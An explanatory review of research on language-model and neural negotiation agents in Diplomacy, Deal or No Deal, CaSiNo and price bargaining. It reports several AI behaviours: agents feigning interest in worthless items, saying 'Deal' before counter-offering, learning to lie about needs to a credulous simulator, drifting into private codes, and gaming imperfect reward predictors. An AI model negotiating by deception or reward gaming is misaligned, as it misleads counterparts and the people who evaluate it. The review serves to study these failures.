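The evidence on deception is weaker. The researchers gave a language model summaries of the games, and it produced the hypothesis that deceptive diplomacy had increased during training. They then asked people which of two 250-token excerpts came from later in training. People given the hypothesis as a hint answered correctly only 25% of the time, 23 percentage points worse than without the hint. But excerpts that short seldom contain both a promise and the order that breaks it, so the test could easily have missed a real increase.

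Yan and colleagues also turned ten of the patterns into written advice, such as proposing exchanges and building coalitions, and gave it to an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.2 to 43.7, which they report as clearly significant (p = 0.006). However, that p-value fits 20 games with the advice and 20 without, and they describe playing only ten of each. With ten of each and the reported spread of scores, the p-value would be just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

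### Negotiating more like people

Training on human conversations can shift a model's style in the opposite direction. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human games from webDiplomacy, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and reassuring the other player.

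People who used any of the eight tactics more tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20). These correlations are modest and don't show that the tactics caused the gains. Players who write more use more of every tactic, and a player whose position is improving may have more to write about.

The researchers then took 1,000 negotiations from these games and had three models write the next reply. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it, and differed most in how often it discussed moves and shared information about other players. All three models expressed personal thoughts and offered reassurance less often than people did. Since the models were small, larger ones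 may not differ from people in these ways.

Li and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the sender was gaining centres. All three models moved closer to the human mix of tactics, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but the gaps in personal thoughts and reassurance mostly remained. The researchers did not test whether the fine-tuned models won more games. Counting tactics shows how often a model apologises, but not whether it has learned when an apology will save an alliance.

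## Deal or No Deal: dividing items by conversation

In Deal or No Deal, the score depends only on what two players agree in conversation, whereas a Diplomacy agent can win through tactics even if it negotiates badly. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues introduced the task in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) and trained small neural networks to play it. Their work also became the best-known example of language drift.

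### The task and one division

The players discuss how to divide the books, hats and balls, then separately enter the split they think they agreed on, and both score zero if the entries conflict. Each player's private values for the whole pool add up to 10. At least one kind of item is worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. After ten turns they may give up, which also scores zero.

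The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and collected 5,808 conversations about 2,236 scenarios. The conversations averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn, and 80.1% ended in agreement.

In one test game, a person and a trained agent divided three books, three hats and a ball. A book was worth 2 points to the person and 1 to the agent, a hat was worth 1 to the person and 2 to the agent, and the ball was worth 1 to each. The items can be split in 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 ways. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal gives one player more points without giving the other fewer. The table lists all eight Pareto-optimal deals and two others.

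| The person gets | Person's points | Agent's points | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 books, 2 hats, ball | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 books, 1 hat, ball | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 books, ball | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 books | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 books | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 1 book | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 books, 1 hat, ball | 6 | 5 | No |
| 1 book, ball | 3 | 8 | No |

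The roughly even split of 6 and 5 points is wasteful because, if the agent holds a book and the person holds a hat, they can swap and each gain a point. At one stage the agent offered the person one book and the ball. This was also wasteful, since two books would have given the person another point without lowering the agent's score. They finally agreed that the person would take all the books, for 6 points, and the agent the rest, for 7. In the conversations between people, 76.9% of the agreed deals were Pareto-optimal.

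### Imitation, practice and simulated conversations

Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to predict both speakers' words in the human conversations, and then the final split. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but compromised too easily.

They then improved it by reinforcement learning over 4,086 simulated conversations. Its partner was a frozen copy of the imitation agent. They used a policy gradient method that compared each conversation's score r with the running average μ. In a conversation of length T, the adjustment for the agent's word at position t was proportional to

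0.95^(T−t) · (r − μ),

so later words received more of the credit or blame.

The third method, dialogue rollouts, plans ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation. The agent drafts ten possible messages and simulates five continuations of each, writing both sides itself. It scores each continuation by multiplying the points it would receive by the probability it assigns to the final split, because the two sides may enter conflicting splits after an ambiguous conversation. It then sends the message with the highest average score.

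Suppose the partner offers a deal worth 4 points, and a counter-offer leads to 7 points in four of its five continuations and to no deal in the fifth. Ignoring the adjustment for ambiguity, the counter-offer averages 5.6 points, so the agent makes it. An imitation agent would probably accept the 4 points, because there are only a few ways to say yes and each is therefore more likely than any particular counter-offer.

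The table gives average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero, with the agent's score first.

| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Agreement | Against people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 vs 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 57.2% |

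Against the imitation agent, practice and planning with rollouts both helped a lot. Against people, practice lowered the average score, and only planning without practice raised it. The agent that used both averaged 8.0 points on the deals it closed, but 43% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal. Facebook announced that this agent matched human negotiators because it got better deals about as often as worse ones. That claim compares the agent with its opponents, who also scored zero whenever talks failed.

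Lewis and colleagues found that the agent often rephrased the same demand every turn, and that people preferred zero points to giving in. The pay may have contributed to these refusals. In the original data collection, workers earned a flat fee plus a bonus only for a perfect score, so they lost no money by refusing a bad deal. If the tests used similar pay, people probably refused more often than they would have if points had mattered to them.

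The agents also appeared to feign interest in items they did not want. In one game, an agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else, including four worthless books. When the person refused, it "conceded" the books and kept the hats, scoring 10 to the person's 6. The researchers found numerous such cases and said the agents had learned to deceive, since nobody had programmed the tactic. This is plausible because rollouts select openings that tend to end well. But a greedy first demand followed by a concession would look the same in a transcript, and the researchers did not report how often agents asked for worthless items compared with people.

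### How a shared language drifts

Lewis and colleagues froze the partner because the agents moved away from English when both were learning. The reward depends on the deal, not the wording. Suppose one agent happens to write "balls balls balls" when it wants three balls, and its partner enters a split that gives it three. If the deal scores well, training makes the first agent more likely to write the phrase and the second more likely to read it that way. The phrase then works more often, which reinforces the habit. A proper English sentence would earn no more, so the reward gives the agents no incentive to return to English.

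More formally, let S(m|v) be the probability that a speaker with values v writes message m, and L(a|m) the probability that the listener responds with action a. The probability of each response is

Σ S(m|v) · L(a|m), summed over messages m.

If the speaker replaced every message with a different code word and the listener decoded it, the sum would stay the same, and so would the expected reward. English is just one of an enormous number of languages that would work equally well, much as two drivers can agree to keep to the left or to the right.

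*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives an example in which one of the agents wrote something like "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest. According to Kahn, the researchers changed the training because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, contrary to newspaper reports in 2017 that Facebook had shut the agents down in fear.

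Language drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because no record exists of what each message was supposed to say. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, therefore studied it in translation. One agent translated French sentences into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both agents were trained only on the quality of the German. The German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

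When they froze the first agent and trained only the second, the English could not drift, but the German score still reached 22.4. Drift therefore accounted for at most about a quarter of the improvement. They also tried rewarding the first agent for writing probable English, which raised the English score to 21.6 and the German score to 26.9. But an agent could still learn to use probable English with the wrong meaning, such as, in their example, writing "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. Adding a reward for messages that matched a picture of the scene raised the scores further, to 23.7 for English and 27.9 for German.

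Words can lose their meaning in negotiation too, even when the sentences are fluent. Lewis and colleagues' strongest agent sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the human conversations, words like this usually came just before the end, so the agent had probably learned that using them made its offers more likely to succeed.

### What the remedies cost

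A frozen partner can't learn a private code, so the agent has to use messages that the partner already understands. This doesn't guarantee good English. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on the same task against a frozen partner, without any further imitation. The agent learned to repeat sentences such as "i need the ball." People rated it 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.8 for an imitation agent, and agreed to a deal with it only 33% of the time.

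A partner that is frozen during training also keeps its weaknesses. About 80% of the human conversations end in agreement, so a network that imitates them agrees to almost anything. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the imitation agent accepts a deal worth 0 points to itself and 8 to its partner. An agent that trains with such a partner has little reason to learn to compromise.

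Chawla and colleagues trained an agent against a more stubborn partner, a frozen agent that had been trained in the usual way. If the two had not agreed after 20 messages, both scored zero, so the new agent learned that making no concessions could leave it with nothing. The researchers then tested agents trained by each method in about 100 conversations with people. The new agent failed to reach a deal in 9.7% of its conversations, compared with 19.8% for the usual method. People scored an average of 6.2 with the new agent and 4.7 with the usual one, while the agents' own scores were about the same.

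They also tried changing the reward to

x − 0.75 · |x − y|,

where x is the agent's score and y is its partner's. Agents with this fairness penalty failed to reach a deal in only 5% to 6% of conversations, whichever partner they had trained with, and people liked them more. The obvious next step would be to train against many different partners. Chawla and colleagues attempted this, but training became unstable when the partner changed.

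Lewis and colleagues' other remedy was to keep imitating people during reinforcement learning, with one imitation update after every four reinforcement updates. This seems to have worked. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. But the method requires human conversations about the same task, and it pulls the agent back towards the over-agreeable habits that reinforcement learning was meant to correct. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) proposed a version that doesn't need to keep pulling the agent towards a fixed set of conversations. They repeatedly copied the agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, then had the original imitate the copy's messages. This reduced drift and improved task scores in a translation game.

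He et al. separated strategy from wording instead. Their agent used reinforcement learning only to choose a type of move, such as proposing a particular split, and then adapted a sentence from human conversations to express it. Its human-likeness rating rose to 2.8, but it still reached a deal only 38% of the time because it had learned its strategy against a partner who always gives in, and so would not compromise.

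Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied drift in the private reasoning that language models write before an answer. They proved that a reward for correct answers alone puts no limit on drift, while imitating a fixed dataset does. They also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This seems to conflict with the result from the translation game, but a constraint can help a real training run find a better solution than it would have found without one, as it did there. The theorem also does not show how much reward a negotiator would lose by keeping to ordinary English, because its measure of drift covers the answers as well as the wording, and grows without limit as a model becomes certain of one answer where people would vary.

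Their experiments suggest that drift depends on how much new behaviour a model has to learn. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems. In two of them, reinforcement learning left the reasoning harder for other models to follow than supervised training did. The third, which could already solve most of the problems, hardly drifted.

### Cooperative, semi-competitive and strictly competitive rewards

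Liao and colleagues used self-play on the same task with GPT-3.5, a much larger model that already wrote good English. They compared the original semi-competitive scoring with a cooperative version, in which both players get their combined score, and a strictly competitive, zero-sum version.

The researchers used the same training method, filtered behaviour cloning, each time. Two copies of the model played 500 games, which gave 1,000 records, one per player per game. The researchers kept the records with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They gave the model instructions but no example conversations.

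The table compares the untrained model with the trained one. For the trained model, it shows the highest scores from any round, but the agreement rates from the end of the tenth round.

| Reward | Score in self-play | Score with people | Agreement in self-play | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |

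In the cooperative setting, the best possible average in self-play was 15 points, and the trained model came fairly close. Its conversations grew longer, and it often told its partner what each item was worth to it, which makes sense when both players are trying to raise the same total. After training, 89.6% of self-play games ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, but only 38.0% of games with people did. People sometimes didn't read the model's long messages in full and then entered the wrong split. The model's scores with people also began to fall before the tenth round.

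Under the semi-competitive reward, the best possible average was 7.5. Conversations became shorter and used fewer different words. Liao and colleagues suggest that long arguments tended to go wrong and end without a deal, so the filter removed them. The sixfold gain with people exceeds the 2.5-fold gain under the cooperative reward mostly because the starting score was lower. People have less reason to help the model avoid mistakes when they are bargaining against it than when they share its reward.

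The model mainly learned to finish the game. Before training, it invented items, contradicted itself and broke the rules, and it received error messages in 56% of cooperative games. After training, it received them in less than 1% of games. In semi-competitive games with people, the model reached more agreements with more training but did not get better terms. The correlation between the number of training rounds and its score was 0.29, but it vanished when the researchers left out games without a deal.

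Under the strictly competitive reward, average self-play scores are always zero, so the researchers looked at agreement rates and at games against GPT-4. The model agreed with itself more often during training but did not improve against GPT-4. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal because the model had learned to enter the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Two copies that both do this enter compatible splits, but a copy and a person usually don't. Liao and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the shortage of successful games, which left the model imitating a few that had succeeded in an odd way.

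The reward gives players little reason to talk, because either player can guarantee a score of at least zero by claiming every item. If the opponent claims nothing, the player wins by 10 points. Otherwise the entries conflict and both get zero. Perfect play therefore needs no conversation. A 95% failure rate does not by itself indicate bad play, though the inverted entries were clearly a mistake. This version of the game meets the usual conditions for self-play to find an optimal policy, but that policy would be useless for negotiating.

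Self-play helped much less when the model started with some competence. After fine-tuning on 300 human conversations, GPT-3.5 already scored 4.8 with people under the semi-competitive reward. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. When the starting data was 300 games generated by GPT-4 instead, the score rose from 4.2 to 5.8, then fell to 3.6.

There was no sign of a private language in the cooperative and semi-competitive runs. In semi-competitive games, the share of messages that misstated values, proposed impossible splits or contradicted an agreement fell from 27% to 6%. That isn't strong evidence against feigned interest, because a player can ask for a worthless item without stating its value. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the language to drift, or that large models resist drift better because they have learned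 from so many people's writing. The training method may also have limited drift, since the model only learns to imitate conversations it already produces. The inverted entries show that self-play could still create a private convention outside the wording of the messages.

### What the task isolates and what it leaves out

Deal or No Deal is a good test of whether an agent can find a trade when it doesn't know what its partner wants. A program can list every possible deal, so researchers can measure exactly how much value the players missed. They can also change the players' incentives without changing anything else, as Liao and colleagues did. Games are short and take few resources to run. The task is still in use, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) includes it among six negotiation environments for training a language model against a fixed partner.

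A higher average score may come from better bargaining, fewer rule-breaking messages or a partner who gives in easily. Agreement rates, scores in completed deals and tests with unfamiliar partners help distinguish these causes.

The conversations have little content. The human dataset contains 2,719 different words, compared with 13,928 in a collection of price negotiations that He and colleagues gathered using real advertisements from Craigslist. Most messages are direct offers. Because the items' values are random numbers, players have no reason for wanting a hat, so they have little to explain and no story for the other player to believe or doubt. CaSiNo, a set of negotiations over camping supplies, gives people such reasons. The short conversations also reveal little about what the partner is like, which Chawla and colleagues think may be why training against varied partners failed.

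An agent can do nearly as well as people at Deal or No Deal with the help of simple rules, without being able to persuade anyone. He et al. built an agent that learned from human games which type of move to make, but used hand-written rules to decide which items to ask for. It kept an estimate of its partner's values and, when they disagreed, gave up the item that mattered least to it relative to its partner. It reached agreement with people in 72% of games and scored 5.2 points, the same as its partners. Pairs of people in the same study agreed 78% of the time and averaged about 5.4 points.

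## CaSiNo: campsite negotiations between people

CaSiNo, short for Camp Site Negotiations, is a set of conversations in which two people divide camping supplies and explain why they want them. Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) designed it to keep the exact scoring of Deal or No Deal while giving people more to talk about than offers.

### Supplies, priorities and reasons

Two campsite neighbours divide nine packages, three each of food, water and firewood. Each has a private order of priority, with a package of the top item worth 5 points, the middle item 4 and the lowest 3. A player who got all nine would score 36. The instructions explain that everyone already has the basic supplies and the packages are extras, so any order of priority is believable.

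Before they talk, participants write a reason for each priority, based on their own camping experience. One needed extra water to take medicine, another needed firewood because of arthritis, and a third had two hungry teenage sons. Participants also watch a video lesson that advises them to start with high offers, ask about preferences, show emotion and explain their needs, so the conversations show how people negotiate just after some coaching.

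The pair must exchange at least ten messages. One of them then enters the deal in a form, and the other can accept it, reject it or walk away. If either walks away, both get 5 points. Participants earned $2 plus 8.33 cents per point, so even a deal for two low-priority packages, worth 6 points, paid more than walking away. Only 36 dialogues ended with someone walking away.

The dataset has 1,030 dialogues between 846 people. The dialogues average 11.6 messages of 22 tokens each, much longer than those in Deal or No Deal, though the ten-message minimum must account for some of the extra length.

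Afterwards, participants rated on a five-point scale how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their partner. These ratings matter if the two may have to deal with each other again. They also add information beyond the score. The correlation between points and satisfaction was 0.38, and some people were content with a low score because they found their partner's case convincing. One wrote, "My partner had better reasons for needing the firewood."

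### A deal worth 19 and 22 points

In the paper's sample dialogue, one participant wants water because they go running. The neighbour wants food for morale and firewood for large fires.

| Item | Value to the runner | Value to the neighbour | Runner gets | Neighbour gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Food | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Firewood | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total points | | | 19 | 22 |

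The runner mentions not caring much for fires. The neighbour offers all the water in exchange for all the food, but the runner wants one package of food. The neighbour then recalls the remark about fires and offers to leave the runner one food package in return for all the firewood as well, and they agree.

The two scores add up to 41. The highest possible total is 42, reached by giving every package to the person who values it more. The runner would then get only the water, for 15 points, and the neighbour would get everything else, for 27. The runner gained 4 points by holding out for one package of food, and the neighbour lost 5.

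The deal is still Pareto-optimal. Improving it for one person without hurting the other would raise the total to at least 42, and the only division that reaches 42 leaves the runner 4 points worse off.

If both people have the same priorities, each package is worth the same to both. The total is then 3 × (5 + 4 + 3) = 36 however they divide the supplies, and the game is zero-sum apart from the risk of no deal. For any order of one person's priorities, the other person's can take six orders. One is identical, two allow a total of up to 39, and three allow up to 42, so trading can add at most six points.

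That is a small gain compared with the effect of how the packages are divided, since a person loses 3 to 5 points by giving up a single package. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, the total is fixed at 10 when both players have identical values, while the best deals average about 15. A high individual score in CaSiNo therefore mostly reflects claiming more, and less finding a good trade. People did find some of the available gains, as the correlation between how much a pair's priorities differed and their total score was 0.43.

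### Nine ways to make a case

Three researchers labelled 4,615 messages from 396 of the dialogues with nine strategies. One message could have several labels, and 1,455 messages had none.

| Strategy | Example | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Asking how the partner is today | 1,054 |
| Empathy | Not wanting the partner to freeze | 254 |
| Coordination | Suggesting a deal that benefits both | 579 |
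| No need | Having plenty of water to spare | 196 |
| Asking about preferences | Asking which supplies the partner most wants | 377 |
| Undervaluing the partner's needs | Asking if that much firewood would be too heavy | 131 |
| Appealing to fairness | Objecting that an offer leaves no water | 439 |
| Own need | Wanting firewood because of feeling the cold | 964 |
| Others' need | Wanting food for children on the trip | 409 |

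The researchers class the first five as prosocial and the last four as proself, meaning they serve the speaker. The three labellers often disagreed about empathy and coordination, so the researchers left those two out of the analysis. The next table shows the correlations between frequently used strategies and outcomes. Correlations between about −0.08 and 0.08 are not statistically significant.

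| Strategy | Speaker's points | Speaker's satisfaction | Speaker's liking for partner | Partner's liking for speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | −0.00 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| No need | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Asking about preferences | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Undervaluing the partner's needs | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Appealing to fairness | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
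| Own need | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Others' need | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

The speaker's use of strategies correlated only slightly with their own points and rather more with how both people felt. Talking about other people's needs was associated with a lower score for the partner (−0.17) but no clear gain for the speaker. All of these correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings. The researchers tested 49 combinations of strategy and outcome, of which two or three would look significant by chance.

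As with the tactics in Diplomacy, these correlations don't show that a strategy works. People tend to appeal to fairness after a bad offer, and the bad offer may be what annoyed them. Friendly people may make more small talk and also give everyone kinder ratings. Partners also mirror each other's small talk (the correlation between their amounts was 0.77), so it is hard to tell whose friendliness mattered. The patterns mostly held when the researchers controlled for how far the two sides' priorities differed, but that addresses only one alternative explanation. A proper test would assign tactics at random, for example by having an agent make small talk in half of its conversations.

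### From transcripts to a training environment

An agent can't practise against a transcript, because if it asks for two packages of food where the original speaker asked for one, the recorded reply no longer fits. To turn CaSiNo into an environment, researchers have to supply a partner, a reward and a way to tell when the two sides have agreed.

Researchers can train a model to imitate the human messages in CaSiNo, or they can give a general language model one participant's priorities and written reasons for them, and tell it to negotiate. *Iterative Policy Optimization* takes the second approach.

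The reward is easy to compute if it consists only of points. An agent that gets h top-priority, m middle-priority and l low-priority packages earns 5h + 4m + 3l, or 5 if there is no deal. There are only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to divide the supplies, so a program can also check whether a deal was Pareto-optimal.

Satisfaction and liking have no such formula, so a reward based on them needs a model that predicts people's ratings. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested language models of the GPT-4 generation on this prediction task, and the best correlation between a model's predictions and the partner's actual ratings was 0.39. An agent trained on such a weak predictor could learn to raise its predicted ratings without raising the ratings people actually give it.

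A program must also detect agreement carefully, because people often say "alright" without accepting a deal. In the sample dialogue, the runner restated the whole division before accepting it, and the form then removed any doubt. The environment in *Iterative Policy Optimization* requires both models to accept the deal in a marked box. If a program counted any friendly reply as a yes, an agent could earn points from deals its partner never accepted.

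The partner is the hardest part to get right. About 96.5% of CaSiNo dialogues end in a deal, even more than in Deal or No Deal, so a model that imitates them would probably be just as over-agreeable and teach an agent just as little about compromise. A general language model may not be a better partner. The models Kwon, Weiss and colleagues tested tended to accept unfair offers, and this was hard to change with different prompts.

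When partners are willing to leave, an agent can learn that ruthless tactics backfire. MIT Sloan describes a competition between AI negotiators in which one agent was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to get much value.

A simulated partner might also respond to reasons in ways people wouldn't. If it concedes whenever the agent mentions a sick child, the agent will probably learn to lie about having one, since the score doesn't depend on whether a reason is true. If it ignores reasons altogether, the agent may stop giving them, and the task would then differ from Deal or No Deal only in the items being divided.

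*Iterative Policy Optimization* offers a way to learn from real conversations without a simulator in the training loop. Researchers put the current policy π to use, record complete conversations and train a model to estimate Q(s, a), the reward that π can expect after sending reply a at point s in a conversation. They then train the agent to write replies with higher estimates, put the new version to use and repeat. If a new policy π′ satisfies

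average Q(s, a) under π′ ≥ average Q(s, a) under π

at every point s, its expected reward over the whole conversation is at least as high as before. The guarantee assumes that Q is exact. In practice, the estimate is least reliable for replies unlike those in the records, which are the ones an agent may need to discover. The experiments also used language models as partners, so they don't show how well the method works with people.

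### Selfish and fair agents

The best evidence on how the reward and the partner affect a negotiator comes from a 2023 study by Chawla and colleagues, including some of CaSiNo's creators. They trained an agent against a stubborn partner, but used Deal or No Deal rather than CaSiNo, so the results apply to the camping task only by analogy.

The selfish agents' reward was their own score, while the fair agents' reward also included the fairness penalty from an economic model. A deal that gives the agent 8 points and its partner 4 is worth 8 to a selfish agent but 5 to a fair one, so the fair agent would prefer a deal that gives each of them 6.

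The researchers trained both kinds of agent against three frozen partners: one that imitated people, one already selfish and one already fair. Each of the six resulting agents then negotiated with about 100 people. The averages below count failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
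| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

A selfish agent that trained with a fair partner failed to close a deal most often, presumably because its partner had made concessions for both of them. When selfish agents did close a deal, they averaged 6.79 points, compared with 6.28 for fair agents, but they failed often enough that selfishness brought no clear benefit overall.

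Chawla and colleagues consider the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner the best of the six. It produced the highest combined score, 12.09, but the fair agents scored 11.39 to 11.91, and the standard errors were more than 0.4, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. People rated the fair agents higher, although this selfish agent came close, so choosing by ratings instead of points might lead to a different agent.

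The researchers suggest CaSiNo, with its longer conversations, for another attempt at training against varied partners.

### Language models at the campsite

Writing a sensible next message proved relatively easy for GPT-4. Kwon, Weiss and colleagues had five experts rate replies in 50 CaSiNo dialogues on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4's replies scored 4.05 for coherence and 3.24 for strategy, compared with 4.14 and 3.38 for the human originals, and neither difference was significant.

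But the models missed opportunities. When one person offered to give up all the firewood because they were good at making fires, the models' counter-offers made no use of it. As a conversation went on, GPT-4 got better at identifying its partner's priorities but worse at recalling its own. These results are from an old generation of models, and a single reply isn't enough to tell whether a model would have reached a good deal.

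Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, looked at whether a model acts on what it has inferred. Their system considers the six possible orders of the partner's priorities. At each turn, a language model scores how well the conversation fits each order θ, and the system updates its probabilities:

new p(θ) ∝ fit(θ) · old p(θ).

A planner then uses these probabilities to choose an offer. The researchers trained a second model, with eight billion parameters, to write out the probabilities and an action by itself.

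They tested both on 150 dialogues held out of training, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the six probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct order and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and giving all six orders equal probability scores 0.139. The full system scored 0.085 and the smaller trained model 0.114. A 70-billion-parameter model with prompting alone scored 0.194, worse than equal probabilities would have. Its probabilities came from the votes of only five sampled answers, which probably made it look too certain.

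The trained model often didn't act on its beliefs. It gave the highest probability to the correct order on 116 of the 181 turns that involved a decision, but its action matched what the planner would recommend from the same probabilities in only 49 of those cases (42%). The rate was the same when its belief was wrong.

Some mismatches were not mistakes, however. The planner picks the deal with the highest sum of the agent's points and the partner's expected points, and a model that imitates human bargaining should sometimes depart from that rule. In the sample game, the planner would have made the runner propose the division worth 15 and 27, although holding out for one package of food was worth 4 more points.

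*ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) presents a negotiation agent for the CaSiNo scenario that puts more weight on its own score. The agent handles each turn in three stages. First, a language model interprets the partner's behaviour and priorities. Next, a linear-programming solver, which finds the best value of a sum under a set of limits, works out possible counter-offers. Finally, the agent chooses among them based on how well each fits its strategy and how likely the partner is to accept it. It follows a tit-for-tat principle, matching the partner's cooperation or toughness.

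In the sample game, a solver can calculate the runner's best offer without arithmetic mistakes, given the neighbour's priorities and the fewest points the neighbour would accept. If the neighbour must get at least 22 points, the runner can keep at most 19, as in the actual deal. If the neighbour would settle for 18, the runner can keep 22 by also taking one package of firewood. The solver can't determine the neighbour's minimum, however, and if the agent guesses too low, its offer may end the negotiation.

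Walk-aways seem to be a real drawback of ASTRA's approach. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) describes ASTRA as achieving competitive scores for itself, but with a considerable rate of walk-aways. Tit-for-tat may contribute, because two stubborn sides can keep matching each other's toughness until one leaves. Those scores came from simulated negotiations, with partners that included greedy and fair ones. In the human evaluation, experts rated single turns, so it could not show whether people would walk away from ASTRA, or how much they would like it if they stayed.

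## Price and contract bargaining with computed rewards

When two parties haggle over the price of one item, a program can calculate each side's reward by subtraction, without predicting how satisfied they feel. In 2026, several research groups used such rewards to train language models as buyers and sellers. Some groups had the models negotiate a single price, and one had them negotiate whole contracts.

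### Cost, budget and price

The seller has a private cost c, the least it should accept, and the buyer has a private budget b, the most it should pay. If they agree on a price p, the seller's surplus is p − c and the buyer's is b − p. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

Suppose the cost is 60 and the budget is 100. At a price of 75, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 25, or 62.5% of the 40 available. At 85, the two gains swap. The gains add up to b − c at any price, so the game is zero-sum apart from the risk of no deal. A better negotiator can raise the joint surplus only by closing more of the deals where the budget exceeds the cost.

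Private information can prevent even those deals. Suppose the seller can name one final price and thinks the buyer's budget is equally likely to be 70 or 100. Asking just under 70 guarantees a sale and a gain of nearly 10. Asking just under 100 gains nearly 40 but succeeds only half the time, so the average gain is nearly 20. The seller therefore asks for the higher price, and a buyer with a budget of 70 leaves, although any price between 60 and 70 would have suited both. Telling the seller its budget wouldn't help that buyer, because a buyer with 100 would also claim to have 70.

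*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. They proved that when the buyer's and seller's price limits are both private, no bargaining rules can in general secure every worthwhile trade, however long the haggling lasts, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone takes part at an expected loss.

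### Fifteen thousand negotiations without special training

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (5 December 2026) publicised a Yale University study of bargaining between five leading AI models, without naming the models or the winner. The description matches a tournament in the April paper by Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale. The five models in that paper were leading ones in 2025.

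Each of the five models played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products. For 400 of them the buyer's budget exceeded the seller's cost, and for the other 200 the right result was no deal. The seller listed a price first, and the two sides had up to ten rounds. Models made binding offers through one software tool and sent messages through another, so a price mentioned in conversation could not be mistaken for an offer.

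The table gives each model's average share of the available surplus on the 400 products, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

o3 bargained hard but still had the highest agreement rate in both roles, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then it conceded faster than any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, got the worst prices and closed the fewest deals, 86.4%.

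Some of o3's opponents made deals they should have refused. On the 200 products with no worthwhile deal, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own cost 11.5% of the time.

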